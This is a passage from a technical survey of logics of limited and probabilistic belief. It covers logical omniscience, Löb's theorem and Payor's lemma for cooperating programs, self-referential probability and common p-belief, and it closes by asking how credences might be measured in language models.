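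Belief in this sense satisfies C, because if every body of evidence supports φ and every body of evidence supports ψ, then every body of evidence supports φ∧ψ. C fails if □φ means only that some piece of evidence entails φ. The truth condition is then the same as for frames of mind, and Tom has evidence for each of three incompatible claims.

(On infinite models, even this kind of belief can go wrong. Suppose the evidence consists of the claims that a number is at least 1, at least 2, and so on without end. Any finitely many of these claims are consistent, so they all belong to one body. But no number satisfies them all, and the agent believes a contradiction. A later version by Baltag and colleagues changes the definition to prevent this.)

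In argument-based belief, some evidence can defeat other evidence. Any combination of the evidence counts as an argument, and when two arguments are incompatible, at least one attacks the other. The agent first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts every argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until there is nothing to add. It believes whatever some accepted argument entails.

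Tom trusts the two colleagues more than the others, so "it is not a mammal" attacks "it is a bat" without being attacked in return, and "it can fly" attacks "it is a penguin" in the same way. Tom therefore accepts both claims. Together they imply that the animal is a pterosaur, but he finds this hard to imagine, and the argument that it is a penguin or a bat attacks this conclusion. The conclusion attacks that argument in return, and no accepted argument settles the conflict. Tom therefore believes that the animal can fly and that it is not a mammal, but not that it is a pterosaur.

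The complete logic of argument-based belief consists of E, M, N, D, 4 and 5. Threshold belief with c = 1/2 is the special case in which one argument attacks another if the two are incompatible and the attacker is at least as probable. This special case also obeys principles, such as the Scott scheme, that argument-based belief does not obey in general.

C fails here even though nothing is wrong with Tom's logic. He can form every combination of his evidence, as many as 2ⁿ for n worlds, and compare each with every other. C holds whenever all attacks are mutual, so its failure depends on how the agent ranks conflicting arguments rather than on how much the agent can compute.

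### Inference as a step

A more direct way to represent effort is to make each inference an event that changes what the agent believes. *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) does this with a model based on psychological theories of memory. A neighbourhood function lists the explicit beliefs in working memory, and an accessibility relation represents the background knowledge in long-term memory. The agent explicitly believes φ if the set of accessible worlds where φ is true is on the list.

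Four mental operations change the list:

- Perceiving φ adds φ.
- Forgetting φ removes φ.
- Inferring ψ from φ adds ψ, provided the agent explicitly believes φ and has background knowledge that φ implies ψ.
- Conjoining φ and ψ adds φ∧ψ, provided the agent explicitly believes both.

Two robots, Anne and Bob, look after someone who signals with a coloured light. Red means the person needs help, and green means the person wants to rest. Both robots know the meaning of red, but only Anne knows the meaning of green. When the light turns red, both believe that it is red, but they come to believe that the person needs help only after performing the inference. If the light turns green instead and both attempt the corresponding inference, only Anne learns that the person wants to rest.

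M and C thus become steps an agent can take, instead of conditions it always satisfies. This improves on a static list, but the theory still assumes omniscience in two places.

Background knowledge satisfies all the principles of a normal logic, and Lucas's theorem is true at every world. An agent's background knowledge therefore includes the conditional "if it is raining, then Lucas's theorem is true". An agent who believes that it is raining can infer the theorem in one step, so the number of steps doesn't measure effort.

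E holds for explicit belief too. Balbiani and colleagues prove that once an agent perceives a tautology, it believes every valid sentence. Likewise, a student who notices that 7 is prime comes to believe Lucas's theorem, and would forget the theorem if she forgot that 7 is prime. E even lets an agent get from φ and φ→ψ to ψ without applying modus ponens. If the agent conjoins the two, its explicit belief is equivalent to φ∧ψ, so it only has to drop φ.

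The semantics also does not limit how many beliefs fit into working memory. A limit on the number of propositions would be easy to add, but all the truths of arithmetic would count as one proposition because they are true in the same worlds.

Other logics account for the resources an agent consumes in the process of obtaining information, as in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024). That paper also cites work on agents who can reason about beliefs only up to a certain depth of nesting.

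### Cheap logics and cheap reasoners

The logics that are easiest to compute with may not describe limited reasoners. The usual measure of ease is the difficulty of the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some model makes a given sentence true. The problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time polynomial in the length of the sentence. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

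*On the complexity of epistemic reasoning* (Vardi, 1989) compared logics with neighbourhood semantics under a range of assumptions about agents' reasoning powers. Satisfiability was always in NP or PSPACE, and the ability to combine distinct items of knowledge, which principle C expresses, raised it from NP to PSPACE.

Fagin and colleagues explain how C affects the difficulty of deciding satisfiability. Suppose a sentence states that the agent believes φ₁, …, φᵣ and does not believe ψ. With E alone, this is satisfiable if, for each φ in the list, φ and ψ can differ in truth value. Each test involves only two parts of the sentence, so a satisfiable sentence of length n has a model with at most n² worlds. With C, ψ must also differ from every conjunction of the φs, so the tests involve sets of parts. A sentence with twenty parts has 190 pairs of parts but more than a million sets. Adding M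 and N without C keeps the problem in NP, so the logic of local reasoning is no harder in this sense than ordinary propositional logic.

But these results measure how hard it is to reason about the agent, not how hard the agent's own reasoning is. An agent that satisfies M and N believes every tautology, and recognising tautologies is as hard as showing that a sentence of propositional logic is unsatisfiable. An agent that satisfies only E must still believe both or neither of any two equivalent sentences. Recognising equivalence is no easier than recognising tautologies, since a sentence is a tautology exactly when it is equivalent to "p or not p".

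A logic can have low computational complexity even if it describes an omniscient agent. Background knowledge in Balbiani and colleagues' theory satisfies E, M, C and N and has perfect introspection. With one agent, satisfiability for their logic without the mental operations is in NP, because introspection makes it unnecessary to keep track of many layers of nested boxes. With two or more agents, the complexity rises to PSPACE. The one-agent result shows that satisfiability can be in NP even when a logic includes C.

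A reasoner with limited time and memory needs a notion of consequence that is easy to compute. Fagin and colleagues describe one in which φ and ¬φ have independent truth values, as if the agent kept one database of true claims and another of false ones. The agent believes whatever its beliefs entail in this weaker logic.

Suppose the premises and conclusion are both conjunctions of clauses, where a clause is a disjunction such as ¬p∨q. The agent can infer the conclusion exactly when each clause of the conclusion contains every member of some clause of the premises. A computer can check this in polynomial time, and anything the agent can infer also follows in ordinary logic. For example, the agent can infer p∨r from p. But it can't do modus ponens, which is partly why it is fast. It cannot infer q from p and ¬p∨q, because q contains neither p nor both members of ¬p∨q.

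Artemov and Kuznets (2012) propose a test of omniscience. An agent passes as not omniscient if, whenever "the agent knows F" is a theorem, a computer can find a proof of F in time polynomial in the length of that theorem. Agents in the major modal logics of knowledge and belief fail because "the agent knows F" is only slightly longer than F, while a proof of F may be enormous. Agents in justification logic pass because the corresponding theorem is "t is a justification for F", and its length includes the term t.

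The test is informative about N but not about E. A logic with E alone has no theorems of the form □F, so its agent passes automatically, even though E requires the agent to believe both Lucas's theorem and the claim that 7 is prime, or neither.

### Beliefs that depend on wording

To separate the two theorems, a model has to attach beliefs to sentences and not only to the propositions they express. Fagin and Halpern's logic of awareness keeps the accessible worlds and adds a list of sentences at each world:

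The agent explicitly believes φ if and only if φ is on the list and is true at every accessible world.

If "7 is prime" is on the student's list and Lucas's theorem is not, the student explicitly believes only the former. E, M, C and N can all fail, but each holds in a qualified form: an agent who explicitly believes φ and φ→ψ also explicitly believes ψ if ψ is on the list.

Being on the list can mean that the agent understands the sentence, or that it can work out within a certain time whether the sentence is true. Under the second reading, even word order matters. Fagin and colleagues give the example of 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0, which is easy to compute only for someone who looks at the end first.

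Conditions on the list that seem harmless can bring back omniscience. If the list includes every part of each sentence on it, then an agent aware of φ→ψ is also aware of ψ, and the distribution axiom holds without qualification. Such a condition would be wrong for a reasoner who sees at once that "φ or not φ" is true but has no idea how to settle φ. Song (2022) makes the list less arbitrary by computing it from the agent's belief base instead of assuming it.

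The other approach still defines belief as truth at every accessible world, but lets some of those worlds be impossible. An impossible world is an arbitrary list of the sentences that count as true there. Logical consequence still depends only on possible worlds. The student fails to believe Lucas's theorem because at one accessible impossible world, 7 is prime and 2¹²⁷ − 1 is composite.

Halpern and Pucella recall in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that the impossible-worlds and awareness approaches can each represent an agent who believes exactly the sentences in any given finite set. The impossible-worlds approach needs only one accessible world, at which exactly those sentences are true. The awareness approach makes the agent aware of exactly those sentences and makes no world accessible, so every sentence is trivially true at all accessible worlds. Neither approach therefore has any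 valid principles specific to belief. Both can describe every limited reasoner, but only by listing what the reasoner believes.

Credences distinguish models with awareness from models with impossible worlds. In a model with awareness, credences attach to sets of possible worlds, so equivalent sentences have the same credence, and Lucas's theorem that 2¹²⁷ − 1 is prime has credence 1. Impossible worlds, however, can have positive credence. Suppose Alice has made a few checks on 2¹²⁷ − 1 and gives credence 0.8 to a world where it is prime and 0.2 to an impossible world where it is composite. Her credence that 7 is prime is 1, since this holds at both worlds, but her credence in Lucas's theorem is only 0.8. If belief requires a credence of at least c = 0.9, she believes that 7 is prime but doesn't believe Lucas's theorem, as a student would.

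Threshold belief over impossible worlds can therefore violate E, M and N as well as C. Halpern and Pucella find only one general constraint on credences, which is that they lie between 0 and 1. The credences in φ and ¬φ can add up to more than 1 if the agent gives positive probability to a world where both are true.

| Account of belief | E | M | C | N | Can the agent believe that 7 is prime but not Lucas's theorem? |
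|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold belief, possible worlds only | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | No |
| Frames of mind | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | No |
| Evidence models | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | No |
| Argument-based belief | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | No |
| Explicit belief in Balbiani and colleagues' theory | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
| Awareness | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes |
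| Impossible worlds, with or without a threshold | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes |

Someone who uses impossible worlds still has to say which ones the agent considers and how probable they are. Halpern and Pucella point out that philosophers have debated the metaphysical status of impossible worlds at length but paid much less attention to how to generate them.

If an agent's reasoning procedure is known, it can be used to define what the agent knows. In algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern and Pucella also discuss, the agent knows φ if its algorithm returns "Yes" when given φ. Dolev and Yao's standard model of an eavesdropper works this way. The eavesdropper can split messages into parts and decrypt those for which it has the key, but cannot otherwise break a code. It knows the content of exactly those messages that it can extract by these rules. Such a model describes a limited reasoner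 well, but it covers only one particular algorithm.

### Credences that improve with time

We can also ask how Alice's credence of 0.8 should change as she keeps working. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a theory of credences in mathematical claims that change through computation alone. A separate process lists the theorems of some theory one by one. Each day, the reasoner assigns a credence to every sentence and treats it as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true.

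The theory's main requirement is that no trader whose strategy a computer can generate in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the price of a theorem stayed at 80 cents for ever, a trader could buy a ticket, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and repeat. The credence in every theorem must therefore approach 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the credences converge to limits that obey the rules of probability. So in the limit, the agent is an ordinary threshold believer. E, M and N hold, but C can fail for claims that the theory leaves undecided.

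None of the four principles has to hold on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives positive credence to only finitely many sentences each day, so it leaves infinitely many theorems unbelieved. When it believes a sentence, it also fails to believe nearly all the equivalent sentences, which violates E and M.

Each theorem has a day after which its credence stays above the threshold c. If φ entails ψ and the limiting credence of φ is above c, the agent eventually believes both and keeps believing them. Convergence doesn't guarantee this if the limit is exactly c. But if the theory includes arithmetic, no algorithm can calculate how long the agent needs to believe all theorems of a given length and disbelieve their negations. Such an algorithm would provide a mechanical way to separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved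 impossible.

The agent can nevertheless become confident in theorems before it proves them. If a computer can quickly generate a sequence of theorems, the agent's credence on day n in the nth theorem approaches 1 as n grows, even when the proofs are so long that they appear much later. The agent learns from earlier cases that sentences of this form tend to be true. Where it can find no pattern, it uses frequencies. For a remote digit of π that no fast method can distinguish from random, its credence that the digit is 7 is about 1/10.

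This comes closer than any of the modal logics to describing how a mathematician's confidence grows before there is a proof. But the limits on computation apply to the traders, not to the reasoner, who has to set prices that none of them can exploit. The published algorithm sets these prices by simulating more and more traders and is far too slow to run in practice.

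## What happens when threshold believers reason about themselves and each other?

Some beliefs help to determine whether they are true. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) gives the example of Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. When people cooperate, by contrast, their beliefs often help to make themselves true, as when each member of a group joins a project only if they expect everyone else to join.

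Löb's theorem guarantees cooperation between certain agents when belief means provability. The theorem fails when belief means high credence, but a related result, Payor's lemma, still holds because its proof needs only M and N.

### Löb's theorem and programs that cooperate

Let ⊢φ mean that φ is a theorem of some theory that includes arithmetic. Numbers can code the theory's sentences and proofs, so the theory can also express "φ is provable", written □φ in this context. Löb proved in 1955 that

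if ⊢□x→x, then ⊢x.

The theory can therefore prove "if x is provable, then x is true" only when it can prove x itself. If x is a contradiction ⊥, then □x→x is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the theory's consistency. Löb's theorem thus implies Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof uses necessitation, the distribution axiom, principle 4 (□φ→□□φ) and a self-referring sentence L, which is provably equivalent to □L→x. Arithmetic contains such a sentence for every x, by a result called the diagonal lemma. Assume ⊢□x→x. Then each of the following is a theorem:

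1. L→(□L→x), by the choice of L.
2. □L→(□□L→□x), from 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □L→□□L, by principle 4.
4. □L→□x, from 2 and 3.
5. □L→x, from 4 and the assumption.
6. L, from 5 and the choice of L.
7. □L, from 6 by necessitation.
8. x, from 5 and 7.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In MIRI's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code and play only once. Earlier work had studied programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so even a trivial difference in their code prevents cooperation.

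*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose two FairBots with different code meet. Let a mean that the first cooperates, b that the second does, and x that both do. If x is provable, then so are a and b. Each program can then prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This argument proves □x→x, so x follows by Löb's theorem. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as everything its theory proves is true.

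### Why the theorem fails for credence

Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 in x and is certain of its own credences. It is then certain that it does not believe x. Since a conditional with a false antecedent is true, the agent is also certain of Bx→x. So B(Bx→x) is true and Bx is false, which refutes the formula version of Löb's theorem, B(Bx→x)→Bx.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski 2025) calls □x→x "reliability" and belief in it "trust". By Löb's theorem, a theory that trusts itself about x already believes x. But a person with credences can be confident that their opinion about x is accurate while considering x very unlikely.

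The rule version of Löb's theorem fails too. No threshold believer believes a contradiction, so B⊥→⊥ is valid, and the rule would then make ⊥ valid. A threshold believer can therefore be certain that it does not believe a contradiction, whereas a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

One obstacle is that Löb's proof uses the distribution axiom, which fails for threshold belief. If p and p→q each have probability at least c, q is guaranteed only a probability of at least 2c − 1. Step 4 would therefore yield a weaker belief in x than the assumption Bx→x requires.

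But the loss of distribution, or of C, cannot fully explain why Löb's formula fails, because the formula also fails for certainty, which satisfies both. The agent with credence 0.1 in x is certain that it is not certain of x, so K(Kx→x) is true and Kx is false. Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, identifies the logic of certainty for such agents as the normal logic with D, 4 and 5, which contains everything Löb's proof needs except the sentence L.

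No such L can exist for an agent that is certain of its own credences. When x is ⊥, L would have to be true exactly when the agent is not certain of L. The agent has the same credences at every world it leaves open. If it were certain of L, L would be false at all those worlds, so it could not be certain of L. If it were not certain of L, L would be true at all of them, so it would be certain of L. The same argument works for threshold belief, so it does not depend on C.

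Suppose two agents each cooperate exactly when they believe that the other will. Because Löb's theorem fails for threshold belief, they could either both cooperate or both defect. They cooperate if both are certain of mutual cooperation and defect if both are certain of mutual defection, and their beliefs are correct in either case. If each agent instead cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will, Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection.

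### Payor's lemma

In February 2023, Critch, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, published a lemma of James Payor's that gives another way to guarantee cooperation:

if ⊢□(□x→x)→x, then ⊢x.

If x means that everyone in a group cooperates, then □x→x means that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it will. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) describes this as a statement of the group's trustworthiness. The assumption of the lemma is that the group cooperates if it can verify its own trustworthiness. Under that assumption, each of the following is a theorem:

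1. x→(□x→x), a tautology.
2. □x→□(□x→x), from 1.
3. □(□x→x)→x, the assumption.
4. □x→x, from 2 and 3.
5. □(□x→x), from 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from 3 and 5.

Critch derived step 2 from necessitation and distribution. Abram Demski pointed out in March 2023 that M is enough, because x entails □x→x. Step 5 needs N, and the other steps use only ordinary propositional logic. The lemma therefore holds for threshold belief at every threshold below 1.

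| Principle | Löb's proof | Payor's proof | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Used | Used | Holds |
| M | Used | Used | Holds |
| Distribution axiom | Used | Not used | Fails |
| 4, □φ→□□φ | Used | Not used | Holds if the agent is certain of its own credences |
| A sentence L equivalent to □L→x | Used | Not used | For x = ⊥, impossible if the agent is certain of its own credences |

When □ means provability, Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof but not a new kind of agent. Löb's theorem makes □(□x→x) equivalent to □x, so, as *Is there only one FairBot?* points out, a program that uses Payor's condition for cooperation behaves just like the original FairBot.

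For credence the two conditions differ, and the difference stops the belief in mutual defection from being self-fulfilling. Suppose both agents now cooperate whenever they believe Bx→x, and both are certain of mutual defection. They are then certain that they do not believe x, so they are certain of Bx→x and cooperate.

### Three agents with different thresholds

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, extends the result to groups whose members require different amounts of evidence. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and let x mean that all three cooperate. Write B₀.₉φ for "φ has credence above 0.9". Each agent cooperates if its credence in

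B₀.₉x→x

is above its own threshold. If this conditional has credence above 0.9, its credence is above all three thresholds, and everyone cooperates. So B₀.₉(B₀.₉x→x)→x is a theorem, and by Payor's lemma x is too.

This argument assumes that the three agents have the same credences, although Kumar introduces a separate credence function for each. If Carol has credence 0.95 in the conditional, nothing follows about Alice's credence in it. An easy repair is to let □φ mean that each agent's credence in φ is above that agent's own threshold. M and N hold for every agent separately, so they hold for □. If each agent cooperates when it believes □x→x, then □(□x→x) implies x, and the lemma applies. The agents then don't need to share credences or a threshold.

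A comment on Kumar's post considers less reliable agents. Suppose meeting an agent's condition guarantees only a credence above 0.9 that the agent will cooperate. With three agents, the uncertainties add up to less than 0.3, so the credence in x, the statement that all three cooperate, is above 0.7. Applying Payor's lemma to the sentence "x has credence above 0.7" then proves that sentence. Demski replied that this result is looser because it establishes what the agents expect, not what they do. If their credences are accurate, an observer should also expect cooperation.

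The agents can also be unsure whether the others follow the rule. Let R be the sentence □(□x→x)→x, which is true if the group does in fact cooperate when everyone believes it to be trustworthy. If R and □x are both true, then □(□x→x) is true by M, so x is true by R. R therefore entails □x→x. By M again, if everyone believes R, everyone believes □x→x. This proves

R∧□R→x

without N. So the group cooperates if R is true and each member's credence in R is above that member's threshold. Alice can leave a chance of almost 0.4 that R is false, and Carol a chance of almost 0.1.

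This is an advantage over cooperation based on Löb's theorem, which Demski describes as fragile because it depends on which formal theories the agents use to search for proofs. Two agents may fail to cooperate because one's theory is slightly stronger than the other's, even if both agents consider both theories almost certainly sound.

### What happens when one agent always defects?

Payor's condition has a serious drawback for threshold believers. Suppose Carol always defects and everyone knows it. Then x is impossible, so Alice is certain that the group does not believe x. She is therefore certain of □x→x, and she cooperates. Bob does the same, and Carol exploits them both.

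Agents that rely on proofs avoid this mistake. When x is refutable, □x→x amounts to the claim that their theory is consistent, which a consistent theory cannot prove. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author recalls being surprised that proving the program defects against a constant defector requires assuming consistency. Threshold believers can make the mistake because they are certain that they do not believe contradictions, which is also why Löb's theorem failed for them.

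Changing the condition does not help if it depends only on an agent's credences about who will cooperate. Two agents with the same rule could each be certain that the other will defect. If the rule then makes them cooperate, a constant defector can exploit them. If it makes them defect, their beliefs are again self-fulfilling. So no such rule can both resist exploitation and guarantee cooperation with a copy of itself.

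An agent that did both would have to distinguish an opponent who defects regardless from one who defects only because it expects defection. That requires beliefs about how the opponent decides as well as what it will do. FairBot gets this information from the opponent's code. Demski has tried to turn Payor's lemma into a general method for making decisions, but wrote in November 2025 that he did not yet know how to do so for probabilistic agents.

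### Can an agent have credences about those same credences?

Agents that read each other's code can construct sentences about their own credences, just as one can construct L in arithmetic. M and N must then hold for these sentences too, and it is not obvious that they consistently can. Demski left this question open when he proposed the probabilistic lemma.

Introspection causes trouble immediately. Let λ be a sentence that is provably equivalent to ¬Bλ, so that λ is true exactly when the agent does not believe it. If M, N, D and principle 4 all hold, the following are theorems:

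1. Bλ→¬λ, by the choice of λ.
2. BBλ→B¬λ, from 1 by M.
3. Bλ→BBλ, by principle 4.
4. Bλ→B¬λ, from 2 and 3.
5. ¬Bλ, from 4 by D.
6. λ, from 5 and the choice of λ.
7. Bλ, from 6 by N, which contradicts 5.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, give the corresponding argument for probability 1. "Type-free" means that the theory assigns probabilities to sentences that themselves mention probability. They show that several related principles are also inconsistent with the basic rules of such a theory:

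- If φ has credence below 1, the agent is certain that it does.
- If the agent is certain that φ has credence below 1, then it does.
- If the agent gives positive credence to its credence in φ being a, then its credence in φ, conditional on this, is a.

The third principle, which Bas van Fraassen had called uncontroversial, fails when λ is instead the sentence "λ has credence below 1". Conditional on λ having credence 1, λ is false, so the agent's credence in it must be 0, but the principle requires 1. The agent can avoid this conflict only by giving credence 0 to "λ has credence 1". That sentence is the negation of λ, so λ must have credence 1. Because this is now a theorem, the agent must also give credence 1 to "λ has credence 1", which contradicts giving it credence 0.

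These results concern principles that the theory can prove, because the arguments apply N to the principles' consequences. An introspection principle could therefore still be true of an agent whose theory does not include it. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, by Campbell-Moore, suggests another way to avoid the results, by restating introspection using a truth predicate.

### Allowing a small error

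MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announces an early response to the problem, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate. Christiano and colleagues showed that such a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function, as long as the function represents its own values slightly inexactly.

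Their reflection principle holds for all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent is thus certain of every open interval with rational endpoints that contains its credence, but it need not be certain of the credence's exact value. If φ has credence 0.7, the agent is certain that this credence is between 0.699 and 0.701, and certain that it is between 0.69999 and 0.70001.

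*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why the principle runs in only one direction. If the converse also held, a sentence G equivalent to "G has credence below 1" would have credence below 1 exactly when it had credence 1. The one-directional principle avoids this contradiction. The existence proof maps each probability function to the set of functions that would describe it correctly to within any positive error. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields at least one function that describes itself correctly in this sense, but the proof does not show how to compute one.

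Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If an agent's credence in the statement were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that the statement was true. If its credence were above 0.3, it would be certain that the statement was false. Its credence must therefore be exactly 0.3. The agent considers it 30% likely that its credence is very slightly below 0.3 and 70% likely that it is not.

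A similar sentence can arise in a prisoner's dilemma. The program in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* cooperates if it can prove that, if its own cooperation is provable, the opponent will cooperate. If we replace provability with threshold belief and the opponent is certain to defect, then y, the statement that the program cooperates, is equivalent to B¬By. The program therefore cooperates exactly when it believes that it does not believe it will cooperate.

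An agent certain of its own credences cannot have consistent beliefs about y. If it believes y, it is certain that it believes y, so B¬By is false and it is certain to defect. If it does not believe y, it is certain to cooperate. Under the reflection principle, its credence in y must be exactly c. With c = 0.9, the program is 90% confident that it will cooperate with an opponent that is certain to defect.

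### Is the probabilistic lemma consistent?

Kumar used this logic to argue that the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma is consistent. The argument relies on the claim that a sentence has credence 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski objected that this claim is false. Let L now be the sentence "L has credence below 1". If L had credence below 1, the reflection principle would make the agent certain of that, and so certain of L. L must therefore have credence 1. This makes L false, so a theory that proves only truths does not prove L.

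Kumar's derivation of M has another gap when x→y is provable and x's credence is exactly at the threshold c. Kumar treats Bx→By as trivially certain in this case because the agent does not believe x. But the reflection principle does not make the agent certain of this, as Yudkowsky's example shows. In a later note, Kumar called the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asked readers not to take it literally, but stood by some of its core intuitions.

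The theory that Cieśliński and colleagues propose provides a better foundation. It combines arithmetic with the following principles:

- Every credence is between 0 and 1.
- A purely mathematical sentence has credence 1 exactly when it is true.
- The credence of ¬φ is 1 minus the credence of φ.
- The credence of φ∨ψ is the sum of the credences of φ and ψ, minus the credence of φ∧ψ, and is at least as high as the credence of either.
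- If φ is a theorem, so is "φ has credence 1".

The last principle gives N. It also gives M, because Cieśliński and colleagues prove that ψ is at least as probable as φ whenever φ→ψ has credence 1. So if φ→ψ is a theorem, the theory proves Bφ→Bψ. They also prove that the theory is consistent and that all its theorems are true under an interpretation with the ordinary natural numbers. Although they do not discuss Payor's lemma, its proof works for threshold belief in their theory. The two rules Demski needed are therefore consistent, even for sentences that refer to their own probability.

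The model that establishes consistency assigns only credences 0 and 1, but a variant of its construction allows uncertainty. Suppose there are two worlds, each with weight 1/2, and a coin lands heads in one and tails in the other. The construction starts with any interpretation of the word "credence". At the next stage, a sentence's credence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true under that interpretation, which is 1 if it is true at both worlds, 1/2 if it is true at one and 0 if it is true at neither. This step is then repeated with the new interpretation.

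From the first revision onwards, the credences obey the rules of probability, and heads always has credence 1/2. The credence of "this sentence has credence below 1" keeps alternating between 0 and 1, because each revision sets it to 1 if the sentence was true at the previous stage and to 0 if it was false. Every theorem, however, is true at both worlds from some stage on. Each use of the rule that theorems have credence 1 delays this by at most one stage, and a proof uses the rule only finitely many times. A contradiction is not true at any stage, so the theory cannot prove one.

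Cieśliński and colleagues also studied a stronger theory whose probabilities satisfy an infinite version of additivity. The theory is consistent, but for some property it proves separately that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, while also proving that some number lacks it. They therefore recommend the finite version as the basis for further work.

In May 2026, LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic generalisation as only a possibility. This was too cautious about the consistency of M and N. Carol illustrates the harder problem, which is that a consistent theory can still lead an agent to cooperate with someone who will certainly defect.

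### Common p-belief

The agents in these proofs know each other's decision rules and can reason about them in a shared theory. People usually have different information. Economists use common knowledge to describe what such people share. A statement φ is common knowledge when everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge in this definition with high credence. Their "p-belief" is credence of at least p, where p plays the role of the threshold c.

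A proposition E is evident if everyone has credence of at least p in E whenever E is true. Then φ is common p-belief at a world if some evident E is true there and everyone has credence of at least p in φ whenever E is true.

For example, suppose someone draws one of eleven cards, numbered 1 to 11. Ann learns only whether it is card 11, and Bob learns only whether it is card 1. Let E be the proposition that the card is one of 2 to 10. When E is true, Ann can rule out only card 11 and Bob can rule out only card 1. Each is left with ten cards, nine of which make E true, so each has credence 9/10 in E. E is therefore evident at p = 0.9 and is common 0.9-belief whenever it is true, although neither Ann nor Bob is certain of it.

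The set of worlds where φ is common p-belief is a fixed point. It is the largest set X that contains exactly the worlds where everyone has credence of at least p in φ and at least p in X. M guarantees that such a set exists, even without C, because adding worlds to X can never make anyone stop believing it.

The failure of C matters when there are three or more agents. Ann may believe that Bob believes φ and also believe that Carol believes φ, without believing that both do. Common p-belief requires her to believe the conjunction, so it is not enough to check each chain of the form "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol believes φ" separately.

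Monderer and Samet used common p-belief to generalise Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem. Both theorems assume that the agents started with the same credences and then conditioned on different information. Aumann showed that if their current credences in φ are common knowledge, they must be equal. Monderer and Samet showed that if the credences are common p-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1−p).

To see why, let E be the evident proposition, let a be the original credence in φ given E, and let r be Ann's current credence in φ. Because Ann is certain of her own credences, r is the same at every world in E. Now combine all the information states that Ann could be in when E is true. Given that she is in one of them, the original credence in φ is r, and the original credence in E is some number q that is at least p. If b is the original credence in φ given that she is in one of these states but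 E is false, then

r = qa + (1−q)b.

So r differs from a by (1−q) times the difference between a and b, and this product is at most 1−p. Bob's credence also differs from r by at most 1−p, so Ann's and Bob's credences differ by at most 2(1−p).

The equation gives a stronger result. Since q is at least p and b is between 0 and 1, r lies between pa and pa + (1−p). Bob's credence lies in the same interval, so the two differ by at most 1−p. Zvika Neeman published this improvement in 1996.

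The card example shows that no smaller bound is possible. Let φ mean that the card is 5 or lower, and suppose the card is from 2 to 10. Ann's credence in φ is 5/10, because five of the ten cards she considers possible are 5 or lower. Bob's is 4/10, because he has ruled out card 1. Ann's credence would be different if the card were 11, and Bob's would be different if it were 1, so their credences are 0.5 and 0.4 exactly when E is true. These credences are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1.

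Common p-belief can support cooperation but doesn't ensure it. Suppose Ann and Bob each join a project only if they have at least 0.9 credence that the other will join. If Ann joins unless she sees card 11, and Bob joins unless he sees card 1, then on cards 2 to 10 each has exactly 0.9 credence that the other will join, and both join. But if each is certain that the other will never join, neither joins, and both beliefs are correct.

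## Do these logics fit the behaviour of AI agents?

A logic of belief can describe what an AI system believes, specify what a system ought to believe, or help a developer check a designed agent against a specification. A violation means something different in each case. If a system believes φ∧ψ without believing φ, a logic that includes M describes it inaccurately. But if M is part of a specification, the system is at fault.

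### Does a language model have credences?

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that these numbers are not probabilities of propositions and do not measure how strongly a model believes anything. If a model has no credences, or degrees of belief, then the rules of probability for credences do not apply to it.

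Researchers who look for credences in a model can:

- ask it to state a probability;
- ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability that the answer's first token is "yes";
- ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree;
- train a probe, a separate program that takes the model's internal activity as input, to tell which sentences the model represents as true.

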